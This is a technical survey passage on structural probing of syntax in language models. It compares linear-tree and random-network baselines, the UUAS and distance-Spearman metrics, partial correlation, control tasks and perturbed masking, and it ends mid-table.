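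BERT's first layer already receives vectors of this type, and Vigneaux and colleagues probed them as one of 26 points in BERT-base. The baseline therefore requires one extra probe in any model that adds position codes at the start. In GPT-J or ModernBERT, researchers would have to add the codes themselves.

### Why the strongest baseline depends on the language

Chi and colleagues used a random version of multilingual BERT as their second baseline. They replaced the weights of the attention layers with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, but kept the trained word-piece vectors and position codes. The baseline is therefore close to a random mixture of static vectors and position codes. It scored about the same at every layer, and they reported the results from layer 7.

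The random network averages 52.9 UUAS over the 11 languages, compared with 47.9 for the linear tree, but there are large differences between languages. In the table below, the last column is the trained model's score minus the higher of the two baselines.

| Language | Random network | Lead over linear tree | Trained model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 49.8 | −7.3 | 15.7 |
| Persian | 43.2 | −9.4 | 18.1 |
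| Indonesian | 53.2 | −2.0 | 19.2 |
| French | 61.2 | +14.8 | 20.1 |
| Finnish | 54.9 | +4.8 | 21.4 |
| Chinese | 41.1 | −3.1 | 22.1 |
| English | 57.4 | +15.9 | 22.7 |
| Latvian | 53.0 | +6.0 | 24.1 |
| Spanish | 55.3 | +10.7 | 24.1 |
| Czech | 57.3 | +11.9 | 26.4 |
| German | 55.2 | +12.4 | 28.2 |

The random network surprisingly sometimes scores below the linear tree, even though its input includes position codes. The most likely reason is that the probe is trained to predict distances accurately rather than to produce the best spanning tree. The random layers may also make the position codes harder to recover. Either way, the score comes from one probe, and another might have scored higher on the same vectors.

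This is why the stronger baseline has to be chosen separately for each language. Both baselines show how much a method can score without any syntax learned in pretraining, so a trained model has to beat the higher one. Using the same baseline for every language can reverse a comparison between them. Multilingual BERT gains 27.5 points over the random network in Persian and 22.7 in English, but over the linear tree it gains 18.1 in Persian and 38.6 in English. With the stronger baseline in each language, which is the linear tree in Persian and the random network in English, English leads by 4.6 points.

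The choice of baseline also changes how far the languages that Chi and colleagues call Western European lead the other six. Their lead is 15.5 points when we subtract the linear tree, but only 4.2 when we subtract the stronger baseline, which includes word identity and untrained context. (Chi and colleagues give 6.7 in their text, which does not match the scores in their table.) The stronger baseline is still only a minimum, since a better combination of words and positions might score higher than either baseline.

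### Models trained on shuffled text

A random network lacks everything that pretraining provides, including knowledge of which words occur together. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, separated this knowledge from word order by training RoBERTa models on scrambled text. In one version they shuffled each sentence so that no word stayed in its place. In others they shuffled groups of two, three or four words, keeping the order within each group. In the most extreme version they drew words at random according to their frequency, so the text had neither word order nor meaningful word combinations.

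They then trained probes on ordinary treebank sentences in their natural order. These probes resemble a standard parser and predict each word's head, so their scores account for direction and are not comparable with UUAS. The Penn Treebank results are as follows.

| Pretraining text | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 66.5 | 87.0 |
| Groups of four shuffled | 66.5 | 85.6 |
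| Groups of two shuffled | 64.7 | 84.7 |
| Single words shuffled | 57.2 | 79.4 |
| Words drawn at random | 57.3 | 80.1 |

With the nonlinear probe, a model trained on natural text scores only 7.6 points higher than one trained on shuffled sentences. Preserving pairs of words recovers 5.3 of those points, so most of the advantage comes from very short stretches of text. Information about which words share a sentence doesn't seem to help, because the model trained on shuffled sentences does no better than the one trained on random words. A probe of this kind can evidently learn most of the parsing itself from word vectors and position codes, so its score of 87 is weak evidence of what the model learned from word order.

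Sinha and colleagues also tested the models without training a probe. They checked whether each model ranked the correct verb form above the incorrect one in sentences with a distracting noun between subject and verb. The model trained on natural text was right in 91.2% of cases and the one trained on shuffled groups of four words in 66.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. These two models had equal scores on the linear probe. Sinha and colleagues concluded that probes with trained parameters can miss syntactic failures that direct tests reveal.

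The shuffled models had some information about word order, however. Sinha and colleagues shuffled words before splitting them into pieces, so the pieces of a long word stayed together and in order. Ravishankar and colleagues argued that this taught the models to treat nearby positions as related. They also noted that short sentences often keep some of their original word pairs by chance. In the model trained on shuffled single words, a linear map still recovered 60% of the variation in position, close to the 68% for the normal model. The high parsing scores therefore show that pretraining on natural order adds little for a probe that already has access to position, not that a probe can find trees without order.

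Vigneaux and colleagues got a very different result when they applied an actual structural probe to the model trained on shuffled single words. Its UUAS peaked at 9.3, compared with 81.5 for BERT-base, and was at least 8.4 at all 13 points they tested. They took this to confirm that the shuffled model does not recover dependency trees at any depth.

A score of 9.3 is too low for that explanation. It is about what a random tree would get, and far below the 26.8 that ELMO0 gets from word identity alone. The shuffled model has word vectors, and Ravishankar and colleagues found position information in its output. The experiment may contain an error, for instance in matching the model's vectors to the treebank's words. Probing an untrained RoBERTa with the same code would be a quick check. If it also scored near 10, the procedure would be at fault, not the shuffled pretraining.

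### Newer models and scores during training

Recent text models score above the old baselines on the Penn Treebank. The five models of Vigneaux and colleagues all score at least 16 points above PROJ0. The comparison is rough, because PROJ0 uses ELMo's word vectors and was scored on a different section of the treebank. A random version of each model would be a better baseline.

On Universal Dependencies the margin can be much smaller. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* describes peak scores of 56 to 67 for its 13 probes as "substantial recovery of dependency structure". Chi and colleagues' random network scored 57.4 on English UD trees, so training may contribute little to the lowest of the 13 scores. This problem affects the paper's main results less, because they compare different constructions using the same probe.

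The most careful recent uses of the linear tree are in studies of speech models, which learn from audio without text. In *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) used a synthetic voice to read an English UD treebank aloud and averaged each model's activity over each word's duration. They scored the probes by rank correlation instead of UUAS. A 94-million-parameter speech model reached 0.76, not far below the 0.82 of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which received the sentences as text.

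As controls, Orhan and colleagues used speech models of the same type trained on music, environmental sounds or French. These also scored fairly high, despite little or no exposure to English. To find out why, the team correlated the probes' distances with both linear distance and gold tree distance. The two correlations were similar for the control models, whereas models trained on English matched the gold trees better. The high control scores therefore came largely from word order. The French control is particularly useful because it separates the effect of training on English from that of training on speech in general.

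de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, made a similar comparison with UUAS and repeated it throughout training. They trained six models on 831 hours of Dutch and used a model trained on non-speech sounds as the baseline. For each predicted tree, they calculated its overlap with the parse and with the linear tree. The trees from all six speech models eventually overlapped more with the parse, while those from the non-speech model overlapped more with the linear tree. The parses came from an automatic parser that gets about 88% of heads right, so some of the edges counted as errors were probably correct.

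In this comparison, a correct edge between neighbours counts towards both overlaps and cancels out, so a predicted tree is closer to the parse than to the linear tree if it has more correct long edges than wrong edges between neighbours. This is a useful test for syntax beyond the chain, but a poor tree can pass it. For example, a predicted tree with 19 edges might have five correct edges between neighbours, three correct longer edges, one wrong edge between neighbours and ten wrong longer edges. It shares eight edges with the parse and six with the linear tree, so it passes with a UUAS of 42, although the linear tree might score 49 on the same sentence. Researchers should therefore also check that the predicted trees have a higher UUAS than the linear tree. De Heer Kloots and colleagues plot the linear tree's score alongside their results.

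They also show that a score can be misleading early in training. On most of their measures, including those for speech sounds and word forms, a model trained on Dutch overtook one trained on background noise after about 10,000 training steps. It took about 50,000 steps to do so on UUAS, which measures how much of the parse the probe recovers.

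## How rank correlation scores the same trees differently

UUAS uses a probe's distances only to decide which edges go into the tree. Hewitt and Manning's second metric, the distance Spearman (DSpr), scores the distances themselves. The linear tree also does well on DSpr, but the two metrics can rank probes differently and give different estimates of how much a model has learned.

### How DSpr is computed

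Spearman correlation measures how far two lists of numbers agree about order. We replace each number with its rank in its own list, giving tied numbers the average of the ranks they share, and take the ordinary correlation of the ranks:

ρ = Σₖ (aₖ − ā)(bₖ − b̄) / √( Σₖ (aₖ − ā)² · Σₖ (bₖ − b̄)² )

Here aₖ and bₖ are the two ranks of item k, and ā and b̄ are the mean ranks. The correlation is 1 if the lists have the same order, −1 if they have opposite orders, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

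Because only the order counts, doubling or squaring all of a probe's distances changes nothing.

DSpr applies this formula to one word's distances at a time, then averages the results within each sentence length and across the 46 lengths from 5 to 50. Hewitt and Manning chose this range to avoid simple short sentences and lengths that are rare in the test data. Each length has the same weight, so a corpus's only 50-word sentence would count as much as all its 20-word sentences together. Hewitt and Manning say they ignore punctuation for UUAS but don't mention doing so for DSpr, so the two scores may cover different words.

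The documentation of *structural-probes* explains this averaging but leaves one detail open, which is whether the list for a word includes its distance to itself. That distance is zero in both lists, so including it adds a point on which every method agrees. Code that correlates whole rows of the two distance matrices would include it. If there are no ties, the correlation for a word in a sentence of n words then rises from ρ to

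ρ + (1 − ρ) · 3/(n + 1)

If the correlation includes each word's zero distance to itself, random distances would score 0.5 instead of 0 in a five-word sentence and 0.14 in a 20-word sentence. Averaged over lengths from 5 to 50, they would score about 0.15. A DSpr of 0.58 that includes the zeros would correspond to only about 0.51 without them. Researchers should therefore compute a probe's DSpr and the linear tree's with the same code.

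### One sentence worked through

Like the training loss, DSpr is computed mostly from pairs of words that are not joined by an edge. Even a seven-word sentence has 21 pairs and only six edges. The table below sorts the 21 pairs of "The keys to the cabinet are big" by their linear distance and by their distance in the UD tree, with tied ranks in brackets.

| | Tree distance 1 (3.5) | 2 (10) | 3 (16.5) | 4 (20.5) |
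|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear distance 1** (3.5) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **2** (9) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **3** (13.5) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **4** (17) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **5** (19.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **6** (21) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The mean rank is 11. For each pair we subtract 11 from both ranks and multiply the results, and the 21 products add up to 158. The squared differences add up to 735 for linear distance and 706.5 for tree distance, so

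ρ = 158 / √(735 × 706.5) ≈ 0.22

The linear tree has a UUAS of 50% on this sentence, but it ranks the word pairs by distance only slightly better than chance. Two pairs account for much of the poor ranking. "Keys" and "big" are five positions apart in the sentence but one edge apart in the syntax tree, while "cabinet" and "are" are adjacent in the sentence but three edges apart in the tree.

This calculation pools all the pairs, whereas DSpr averages the correlations for individual words. Without self-distances, the correlations for the seven words are 0.15, −0.20, 0.62, 0.68, −0.11, 0.16 and 0.12, and their average is 0.20. The linear tree does worst on "keys", whose three edges connect it to words one, three and five positions away. If we include each word's zero distance to itself, the average rises to 0.52, even though the trees are the same.

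### Why the linear tree still reaches 0.58

On the Penn Treebank the linear tree has a DSpr of 0.58, well above the result for this sentence. In longer sentences, words far apart in the text also tend to be far apart in the tree, because most edges are short. *The distribution of syntactic dependency distances* (Petrini and Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2022) models the probability of a dependency as falling exponentially with its length. The rate changes at a length that averages four to five words and is fairly stable across languages.

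If no edge in a sentence covers more than L positions, two words d positions apart must be at least d/L edges apart in the tree. For example, if the longest edge covers six positions, words 20 positions apart must be at least four edges apart. The linear tree can therefore get the broad order of distances right even if few of its edges are correct. A single long edge weakens the relation, as with "keys" and "big" above, because all the words attached at its two ends are close in the tree even when they are far apart in the sentence.

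Chi and colleagues computed DSpr for the same 11 languages and baselines as their UUAS scores.

| Language | Linear tree | Random network | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.598 | 0.710 | 0.864 |
| Spanish | 0.589 | 0.693 | 0.859 |
| Indonesian | 0.578 | 0.656 | 0.807 |
| Arabic | 0.573 | 0.657 | 0.822 |
| Czech | 0.570 | 0.658 | 0.845 |
| English | 0.567 | 0.659 | 0.817 |
| Finnish | 0.564 | 0.621 | 0.812 |
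| Latvian | 0.543 | 0.608 | 0.798 |
| German | 0.533 | 0.672 | 0.846 |
| Chinese | 0.493 | 0.590 | 0.777 |
| Persian | 0.489 | 0.611 | 0.813 |
| **Average** | 0.554 | 0.649 | 0.824 |

The adjacency share determines the linear tree's UUAS but is a poor predictor of its DSpr. Arabic scores 15.6 points higher than English on UUAS but only 0.006 higher on DSpr. Persian has the third-highest adjacency share of the 11 languages and the lowest DSpr, probably because of the long edges to its sentence-final verbs.

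The random network, a version of multilingual BERT with untrained attention layers, beats the linear tree in all 11 languages on DSpr but in only seven on UUAS. Hewitt and Manning's random network, PROJ0, also looks stronger on DSpr, where its score of 0.73 is about halfway between the linear tree's score and BERT-large's 0.87. On UUAS, its score is about a third of the way from the linear tree's to BERT-large's.

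Word identity alone also does better on DSpr. ELMO0, the set of word vectors with no position information, scores 0.44, although its UUAS is barely more than half that of the linear tree. This is probably because some kinds of words are close to most other words in a tree, while others are far from them. A main verb sits near the root, so most paths to it are short, while a determiner usually sits at the end of a branch. A probe that uses only this information can rank many distances correctly without matching determiners to their nouns.

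The languages that Chi and colleagues call Western European lead on UUAS but not on DSpr. On DSpr, the trained model improves on each language's stronger baseline by 0.013 less in these languages than in the other six. Their advantage is therefore in finding edges and does not extend to ordering distances.

### A parser with the same parameters as the probe

*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) compares the structural probe with a parser that differs only in its training loss. Both have the same parameters, a single matrix B that turns word vectors into distances, but the two metrics rank them in opposite orders.

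The parser's loss comes from the structured perceptron, an older method for training parsers. The loss is the total predicted distance along the gold edges minus the total along the minimum spanning tree. With the invented distances for "Book me the morning flight", the gold edges total 4.6 and the spanning tree totals 4.4, so the loss is 0.2. All of it comes from the one wrong edge, between "the" and "morning". When the spanning tree is the gold tree, the loss is zero, however inaccurate the distances are.

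Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained the parser and the probe on the last layer of multilingual BERT, using UD trees in Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of the nine languages, with a lead of 11.1 points in English, but the probe had the higher DSpr in all nine. The parser's DSpr was especially low in Arabic and Japanese, which they tentatively attributed to longer sentences in those treebanks.

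The parser can reach zero loss by assigning one short distance to all the gold edges and one long distance to every other pair. Prim's algorithm then finds the right tree, but DSpr is lower because all the long distances are tied. For "The keys to the cabinet are big", these distances would give a UUAS of 100% and a pooled correlation of 0.82. In a 20-word sentence with a typical tree, the correlation would be only about 0.5, so a flawless parse could have a lower DSpr than the linear tree.

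To test this explanation, they recomputed the distances by counting the edges between every pair of words in each model's predicted tree, then correlated those counts with the gold distances. The average difference between probe and parser over the nine languages shrank to 0.0006, in the parser's favour, and the large gaps in Arabic and Japanese almost closed. The parser's low DSpr had therefore come mostly from its raw distances, which it was not trained to order correctly among pairs of words not joined by an edge.

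The parser did not pull ahead after this step, which is odd because it had more correct edges in most languages. Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggest that the parser's remaining errors are pronounced. Some wrong edges do lower DSpr more than others. Cutting an edge in a tree of n words splits the tree into parts of a and n − a words, and a(n − a) of the paths between words run through that edge. In a 20-word sentence, an edge to a word at the end of a branch is on 19 paths, while an edge in the middle can be on 100. The parser may have gained mostly edges at the ends of branches, but confirming this would require counting its errors by position in the tree.

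The comparison covers only one layer, and Chi and colleagues found that the structural probe recovers more from layers 7 and 8 of the same model. The parser's 11-point lead in English might be smaller at those layers. Even so, changing only a probe's loss can move UUAS by as much as the difference between two models, so scores from probes with different losses should not be compared.

### The case for each metric

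Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend UUAS. They see no reason in principle to prefer DSpr, and they think anyone proposing a new metric has to show its worth. Parsing researchers have long used UUAS and understand it well. UUAS also separated the two models even after the distances were recomputed from trees, while DSpr did not. They took this to suggest that a good tree yields good distances more easily than the reverse.

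One of their reviewers objected that a parser trained to produce trees cannot show whether the vectors already encoded those trees. They replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, converted into tables of distances. The reply is fair, since both methods fit B to gold trees and need the same controls.

Hewitt and Manning base their case for distances on the claim that the space encodes the whole tree metric, which cannot be tested by counting edges. They also argue that distances explain grammatical behaviour. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the verb "are" must agree with "keys", not "cabinet". "Cabinet" is closer to "are" in the sentence, but "keys" is closer in the tree, at two edges rather than three.

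They also argue that distances depend less on arbitrary conventions, such as whether a preposition is a head. The linear tree's scores support this. If we score it against the Stanford Dependencies tree for the same sentence, its UUAS rises from 50% to 67%, while its pooled correlation stays at about 0.2. Similarly, across whole treebanks, the linear tree's UUAS differs by 7.4 points between the Penn Treebank and English UD, but its DSpr differs by only about 0.01.

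Despite that stability, a probe still loses points if it has learned a different convention from the one it is scored against. The two gold trees for the sentence share five of six edges, and their distances have a pooled correlation of only 0.79. A probe that perfectly reproduced one tree but was scored against the other would lose about as much on correlation as on shared edges.

The better metric depends on the claim. UUAS tests more directly whether a probe can find heads and dependents, and it separates trained models from random networks more clearly. DSpr is needed for the claim that the space encodes the whole tree, and it gives more weight to the edges that connect large parts of a sentence. But because word order alone gives a DSpr of 0.58, a high DSpr doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from linear distance.

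### Removing linear distance with partial correlation

Partial correlation is a standard way to answer this. It measures how closely two quantities agree once we have removed the part of each that a third quantity predicts. Let r(P, T) be the correlation between the probe's distances and tree distances, r(P, L) the correlation between the probe's distances and linear distances, and r(T, L) the correlation between tree and linear distances. Then

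r(P, T | L) = [ r(P, T) − r(P, L) · r(T, L) ] / √( (1 − r(P, L)²)(1 − r(T, L)²) )

The numerator subtracts the agreement we would expect if the probe and the tree were related only through linear distance. The denominator rescales the rest so a perfect probe still gets 1.

Two invented cases show the effect. Both take r(T, L) to be 0.58, the linear tree's DSpr on the Penn Treebank.

| Invented probe | r(P, T) | r(P, L) | r(P, T \| L) |
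|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

For probe A, the calculation is (0.87 − 0.60 × 0.58) / √(0.64 × 0.6636) = 0.522 / 0.652 = 0.80, so its distances follow the tree about as well after linear distance is removed as before. Probe B beats the linear tree's DSpr by 0.02, but its distances are almost identical to linear distance, and little of their correlation with the tree is left once linear distance is removed.

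Papers on probes usually don't report r(P, L), but we can still work out the least that could remain. If a probe has a DSpr of a and the linear tree has a lower DSpr of b, the formula gives at least √((a² − b²)/(1 − b²)), whatever the value of r(P, L). The minimums for Hewitt and Manning's scores are below.

| Vectors | DSpr | Least that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| DECAY0 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| PROJ0 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
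| ELMo, layer 1 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

These are estimates, because each DSpr is an average of many correlations and the formula applies to a single one. A proper analysis would compute the partial correlation for each word and then average the results. Even so, the margin for BERT-large is too wide for linear distance to account for its DSpr.

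However, PROJ0 still has a partial correlation of at least 0.54, even though its network is random. ELMO0 would also keep about 0.54 if its distances are unrelated to linear distance, which is plausible for vectors without positions. The partial correlation controls only for linear distance, so word identity and untrained context can still contribute to the score. A researcher could remove those effects too by adding the distances from a random network as a second control.

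The exact linear tree has no partial correlation, because its r(P, L) is 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this with a baseline that sets each distance to |i − j| plus a small random number. Its spanning tree is still the chain as long as the random numbers stay below half a position in size, and its partial correlation should be close to zero. Another difficulty is that the formula removes only a straight-line relation between the ranks. If tree distance rises quickly over the first few positions and then levels off, some of the effect of linear distance remains.

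### Studies that hold linear distance fixed

There seems to be no published partial correlation for DSpr. Orhan and colleagues computed two of the three correlations it requires when they correlated the distances from speech-model probes with both tree distance and linear distance. They compared these two figures but did not combine them with the third, the correlation between tree distance and linear distance, which can be computed from the treebank alone.

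Several studies of other measures have controlled for linear distance by comparing only pairs of words that are equally far apart in the sentence, which avoids the straight-line assumption. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) did this for interactions between words in BERT and GPT-2. They blanked out one word, then another, then both, and measured how much the joint effect on the model's prediction differed from the sum of the two separate effects. A large difference means that the model combines the words instead of using each by itself.

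Position had the most influence, and neighbouring words interacted most. Singhvi and colleagues therefore grouped word pairs by the distance between the two words and by their distance from the word to be predicted, then computed the Spearman correlation between interaction and tree distance within each group. Every statistically significant correlation was negative, so words closer in the tree interacted more. The correlations were stronger in BERT than in GPT-2, especially for words far apart in the sentence. The plot omits groups without significant correlations, which makes it hard to judge how general the relation is. The trees also came from an automatic parser.

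*Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (2020) reports a similar pattern for recurrent networks on an English UD treebank. Interdependence between words broadly fell as their tree distance grew, whatever their distance in the sentence and their parts of speech, and the pattern was clearer for words further apart. Neither study trained a probe, so a probe learning to parse can't explain any of their results. But both studies measure how words jointly affect a model's output, and a model could show this pattern without its vectors having the geometry that DSpr tests.

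Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021), in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, fixed linear distance at one by swapping two neighbouring words in a Penn Treebank sentence. They then measured how much the sentence's vectors changed in BERT and related models. They took tree distance from the phrase-structure trees, where it reflects how many phrase boundaries lie between the two words. Swapping words further apart in the tree changed the vectors more, and the effect grew from the early layers to the late ones. Untrained versions of the models did not show this pattern.

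Neighbouring words in the same phrase also tend to occur together more often in text, which could produce the same result without grammar. Alleman and colleagues controlled for this with a partial linear regression. They let both the change in the vectors and the phrase boundary depend on co-occurrence through any smooth curve, then related the residuals. At BERT's last layer, the effect of a phrase boundary shrank by about a quarter but remained highly significant. It was no longer significant at the input vectors and the first layer. Controlling for changes in attention with the same kind of regression substantially reduced the correlation with tree distance but did not eliminate it.

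Vigneaux and colleagues used linear distance in a regression to predict the share of edges a structural probe recovers for each grammatical relation. This shows which edges are hard for a probe, but it doesn't cover pairs of words that aren't joined by an edge.

Alleman and colleagues' method would transfer easily to DSpr, where it would remove the effect of linear distance. For each linear distance, we would subtract the average tree distance from the gold values and the average predicted distance from the probe's values, then correlate the remainders. The linear tree would get no credit, because it assigns the same distance to all pairs that are equally far apart in the sentence. A probe would get credit for a pair of neighbours such as "cabinet" and "are" only if it placed them further apart than it usually places neighbours.

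## Control tasks and training-free probes, and why they can miss the chain

A structural probe learns from thousands of gold trees, so some of its score may come from its own training. Some researchers test for this by measuring how well the probe does on a meaningless task. Others extract trees from the language model without training a probe. Both approaches address what the probe learns, but the linear tree scores well without learning anything.

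### A task that only memorising can solve

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a meaningless version of dependency parsing. Each word in the vocabulary gets one of three rules at random: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word. A word keeps its rule wherever it occurs. If "the" gets "first word" and "morning" gets "itself", then in "Book me the morning flight" the correct head of "the" is "Book", and "morning" is its own head.

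ELMo's training could not have encoded these answers in its vectors. The probe has to identify each word from its vector, apply the instruction it learned for that word and find the right position in the sentence. Accuracy on this control task therefore measures how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and they recommend probes that score high on both accuracy and selectivity.

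They trained their probes on the first layer of ELMo, using 39,832 Penn Treebank sentences. The probes predict a head for each word, so the direction of each dependency matters, but the predicted heads need not form a tree. The bilinear probe gives each candidate head j of word i the score hⱼᵀAhᵢ, where A is a learned matrix, and predicts the candidate with the highest score. The other two probes are neural networks with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

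| Probe | Gold heads found | Control heads found | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One-layer network | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two-layer network | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The one-layer network learned the random instructions slightly better than it learned real heads. Its 3.3-point lead over the bilinear probe on real heads could therefore come from a greater capacity to memorise. Even the bilinear probe memorised most of the control task, so it could also detect from ELMo's vectors where a sentence begins and ends.

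Selectivity depends heavily on how the probe is trained. When Hewitt and Liang randomly zeroed 40% of the bilinear probe's inputs during training, its control accuracy fell to 73.7 and its selectivity rose from 6.6 to 16.7. (The 6.6 comes from their table; their text gives 16.7 for the default probe.) Both probes used the same vectors, so a single selectivity figure is weak evidence about the language model.

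### Why a neighbour rule looks selective

None of the three instructions is to attach a word to its neighbour. This matters because a rule that always attaches a word to a neighbour, and picks the correct side whenever the head is a neighbour, finds 48.9% of the heads in the test section of the Penn Treebank. This percentage is the adjacency share.

In the control task, attaching a word to its neighbour is correct only when the second word of a sentence is assigned "first word" or the second-to-last word is assigned "last word". Each has a one-in-three chance, so the neighbour rule gets at most two thirds of a word right per sentence on average, or about 3% in a sentence of 20 words. Its selectivity is about 46, seven times that of the bilinear probe, although it uses no grammar beyond which side to pick.

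A rule that always attaches each word to its neighbor on the same side also gets a high selectivity score. In Klein and Manning's tests on English sentences of up to ten words, a chain with all its edges pointing the same way matched 33.6% of the directed edges. On the control task, it would match about 3% in a ten-word sentence, so its selectivity would be about 30 percentage points.

These rules are fixed, but Hewitt and Liang train a new probe for the control task. A probe that sees only positions could learn to attach every control word to itself, which is right for a little over a third of them. If it learned to attach every word to the next one in the real task, its selectivity would be close to zero. Selectivity can thus be 46, 30 or about zero for methods that get all their real-task edges from adjacency. Linking neighbours adds almost nothing to control accuracy, so subtracting that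 accuracy from the real score leaves the contribution of adjacency in place.

A different control task could remove this difference. We could attach about half of the words in running text to the previous or next word, at random, and the rest to more distant positions. Linking neighbours would then help about as much on the control task as on the treebank.

Selectivity is better at exposing a reliance on word identity. Hewitt and Liang also tested PROJ0, the untrained network that mixes ELMo's starting vectors at random. The bilinear probe found 79.9% of gold heads from PROJ0's vectors, but its selectivity was −4.3, compared with 6.7 on ELMo's first layer. Words are easier to recognise from PROJ0's vectors, which makes memorising easier. But selectivity adds little to the accuracy comparison here, since ELMo's first layer leads PROJ0 by 9.8 points in accuracy and 11.0 in selectivity.

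### The case against punishing memory

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorising. They point out that a lookup table can solve the control task by returning the assigned instruction for each word seen in training and guessing the most common instruction for any other word. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that memorise poorly, even though knowing a language involves memorising many words.

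They propose to measure mutual information instead, meaning how much the vectors R reduce our uncertainty about the annotation T. A probe gives a lower limit:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the annotation before we see the vectors, and H_q(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains when we use the probe's predictions. A more accurate probe leaves less uncertainty and brings the estimate closer to the true value. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however large. They call it a false dichotomy to ask, as Hewitt and Liang do, whether the vectors encode the structure or the probe has learned the task.

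BERT almost certainly gives every word in every sentence a different vector, so the vectors determine the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues accept that, on their view, the vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about the sentence's syntax as the plain text does. BERT may change how easily a probe can extract that information, but they leave defining ease of extraction to others. Pimentel and Cotterell later called the result "rather unintuitive" in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* and proposed a measure that does not assume the true probabilities are known.

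The critique of selectivity is convincing, but a larger probe can use adjacency as easily as a small one. The more useful proposal for our purposes is what Pimentel and colleagues call a control function. It discards part of the information in the vectors, and the gain is what the full vectors add to the remainder:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

In their experiments, c replaces each vector with a static word vector, and the task is to predict the grammatical relation between two words already known to share an edge. Multilingual BERT reduced the uncertainty about the relation by at most 12 percentage points more than static vectors did, and by less than 5 points more in five of the 11 languages. Adjacency cannot help a probe find edges here, because the edges are given. But we could apply the same formula to finding heads and let c keep only a word's position and the length of its sentence.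 The gain would then measure what the vectors add to a guess from position, such as the majority tree.

### Random trees for the structural probe

Hewitt and Liang's control task doesn't suit the structural probe because words that attach to themselves don't form a tree. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) instead used randomly generated trees in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*. They trained probes on BERT-large to predict four kinds of distance between words in an English UD treebank, and scored each by rank correlation, as in DSpr.

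Their version of the probe splits the matrix B into a rotation followed by a separate scaling of each dimension. Any matrix can be written as a rotation, a scaling and a second rotation, and the second rotation does not change distances, so the new probe can represent everything the original can. The split shows which dimensions the probe uses.

| Distance to predict | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Edges between words in the dependency tree | 0.842 |
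| Distance between word meanings in the WordNet dictionary | 0.803 |
| Positions between words in the sentence | 0.979 |
| Edges between words in a random tree | 0.220 |

The correlation for random trees was measured on the probe's training sentences, where memorising would help most. It is low enough to rule out that the structural probe reaches 0.842 by storing individual trees. Limisiewicz and Mareček suggest that the 0.220 comes from general properties of trees. Some of it may come from the metric, since unrelated distances would score about 0.15 if the calculation includes each word's zero distance to itself. A simpler probe that could only rescale the dimensions scored 0.149 on random distances and 0.008 on random depths, which have no such zeros.

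The control does not separate syntax from word order. Subtracting the random-tree score from each of the others gives a selectivity of 0.76 for the plain position probe and 0.62 for the dependency tree probe. Limisiewicz and Mareček treat position as one of the structures a good probe should find, and they include it in the average from which they calculate selectivity. This is reasonable for testing whether probes memorise, which was their purpose, but a measure on which position scores higher than dependency trees cannot be used as evidence of syntax.

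The random trees miss the chain for much the same reason as the random instructions do, since few edges in a uniformly drawn tree join neighbouring words. Random trees without crossing edges would make a harder control, because nearly half of their edges join neighbouring words and a probe could use position to predict part of the answer.

Limisiewicz and Mareček report evidence against a purely positional reading of the dependency score. When they trained a single rotation for all the tasks, the probe used 126 dimensions for dependency distance, and only 23 of these were also used for distance in the sentence. Position was easiest to read in the lower layers, and dependency distance in the upper middle layers.

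### Trees from masked words

BERT learned by predicting words hidden behind a mask symbol, and Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, used this to extract trees without a probe. To measure how much "morning" matters to "flight", they mask "flight" and record BERT's vector at that position. Then they mask "morning" as well and record the vector again. The impact of word j on word i is the distance between the two vectors:

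f(i, j) = ‖H(x without i)ᵢ − H(x without i and j)ᵢ‖

They repeat this for every pair of words and look for the tree whose edges have the highest total impact. Their best results came from Eisner's algorithm, which considers only trees without crossing edges. The method has no trained parameters, but it uses the gold root of each sentence. Wu and colleagues say this may raise the scores slightly, and they gave the root to the baselines too.

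The right chain attaches each word to the next one, and the left chain attaches it to the previous one. PUD is a UD treebank with 1,000 English sentences, and WSJ10 has 7,422 Penn Treebank sentences of up to ten words, converted to UD.

| Method | WSJ10, directed | PUD, directed | PUD, undirected (UUAS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, best method | 58.6 | 41.7 | 52.1 |
| BERT, change in word probability instead of vector | 52.7 | 34.1 | |
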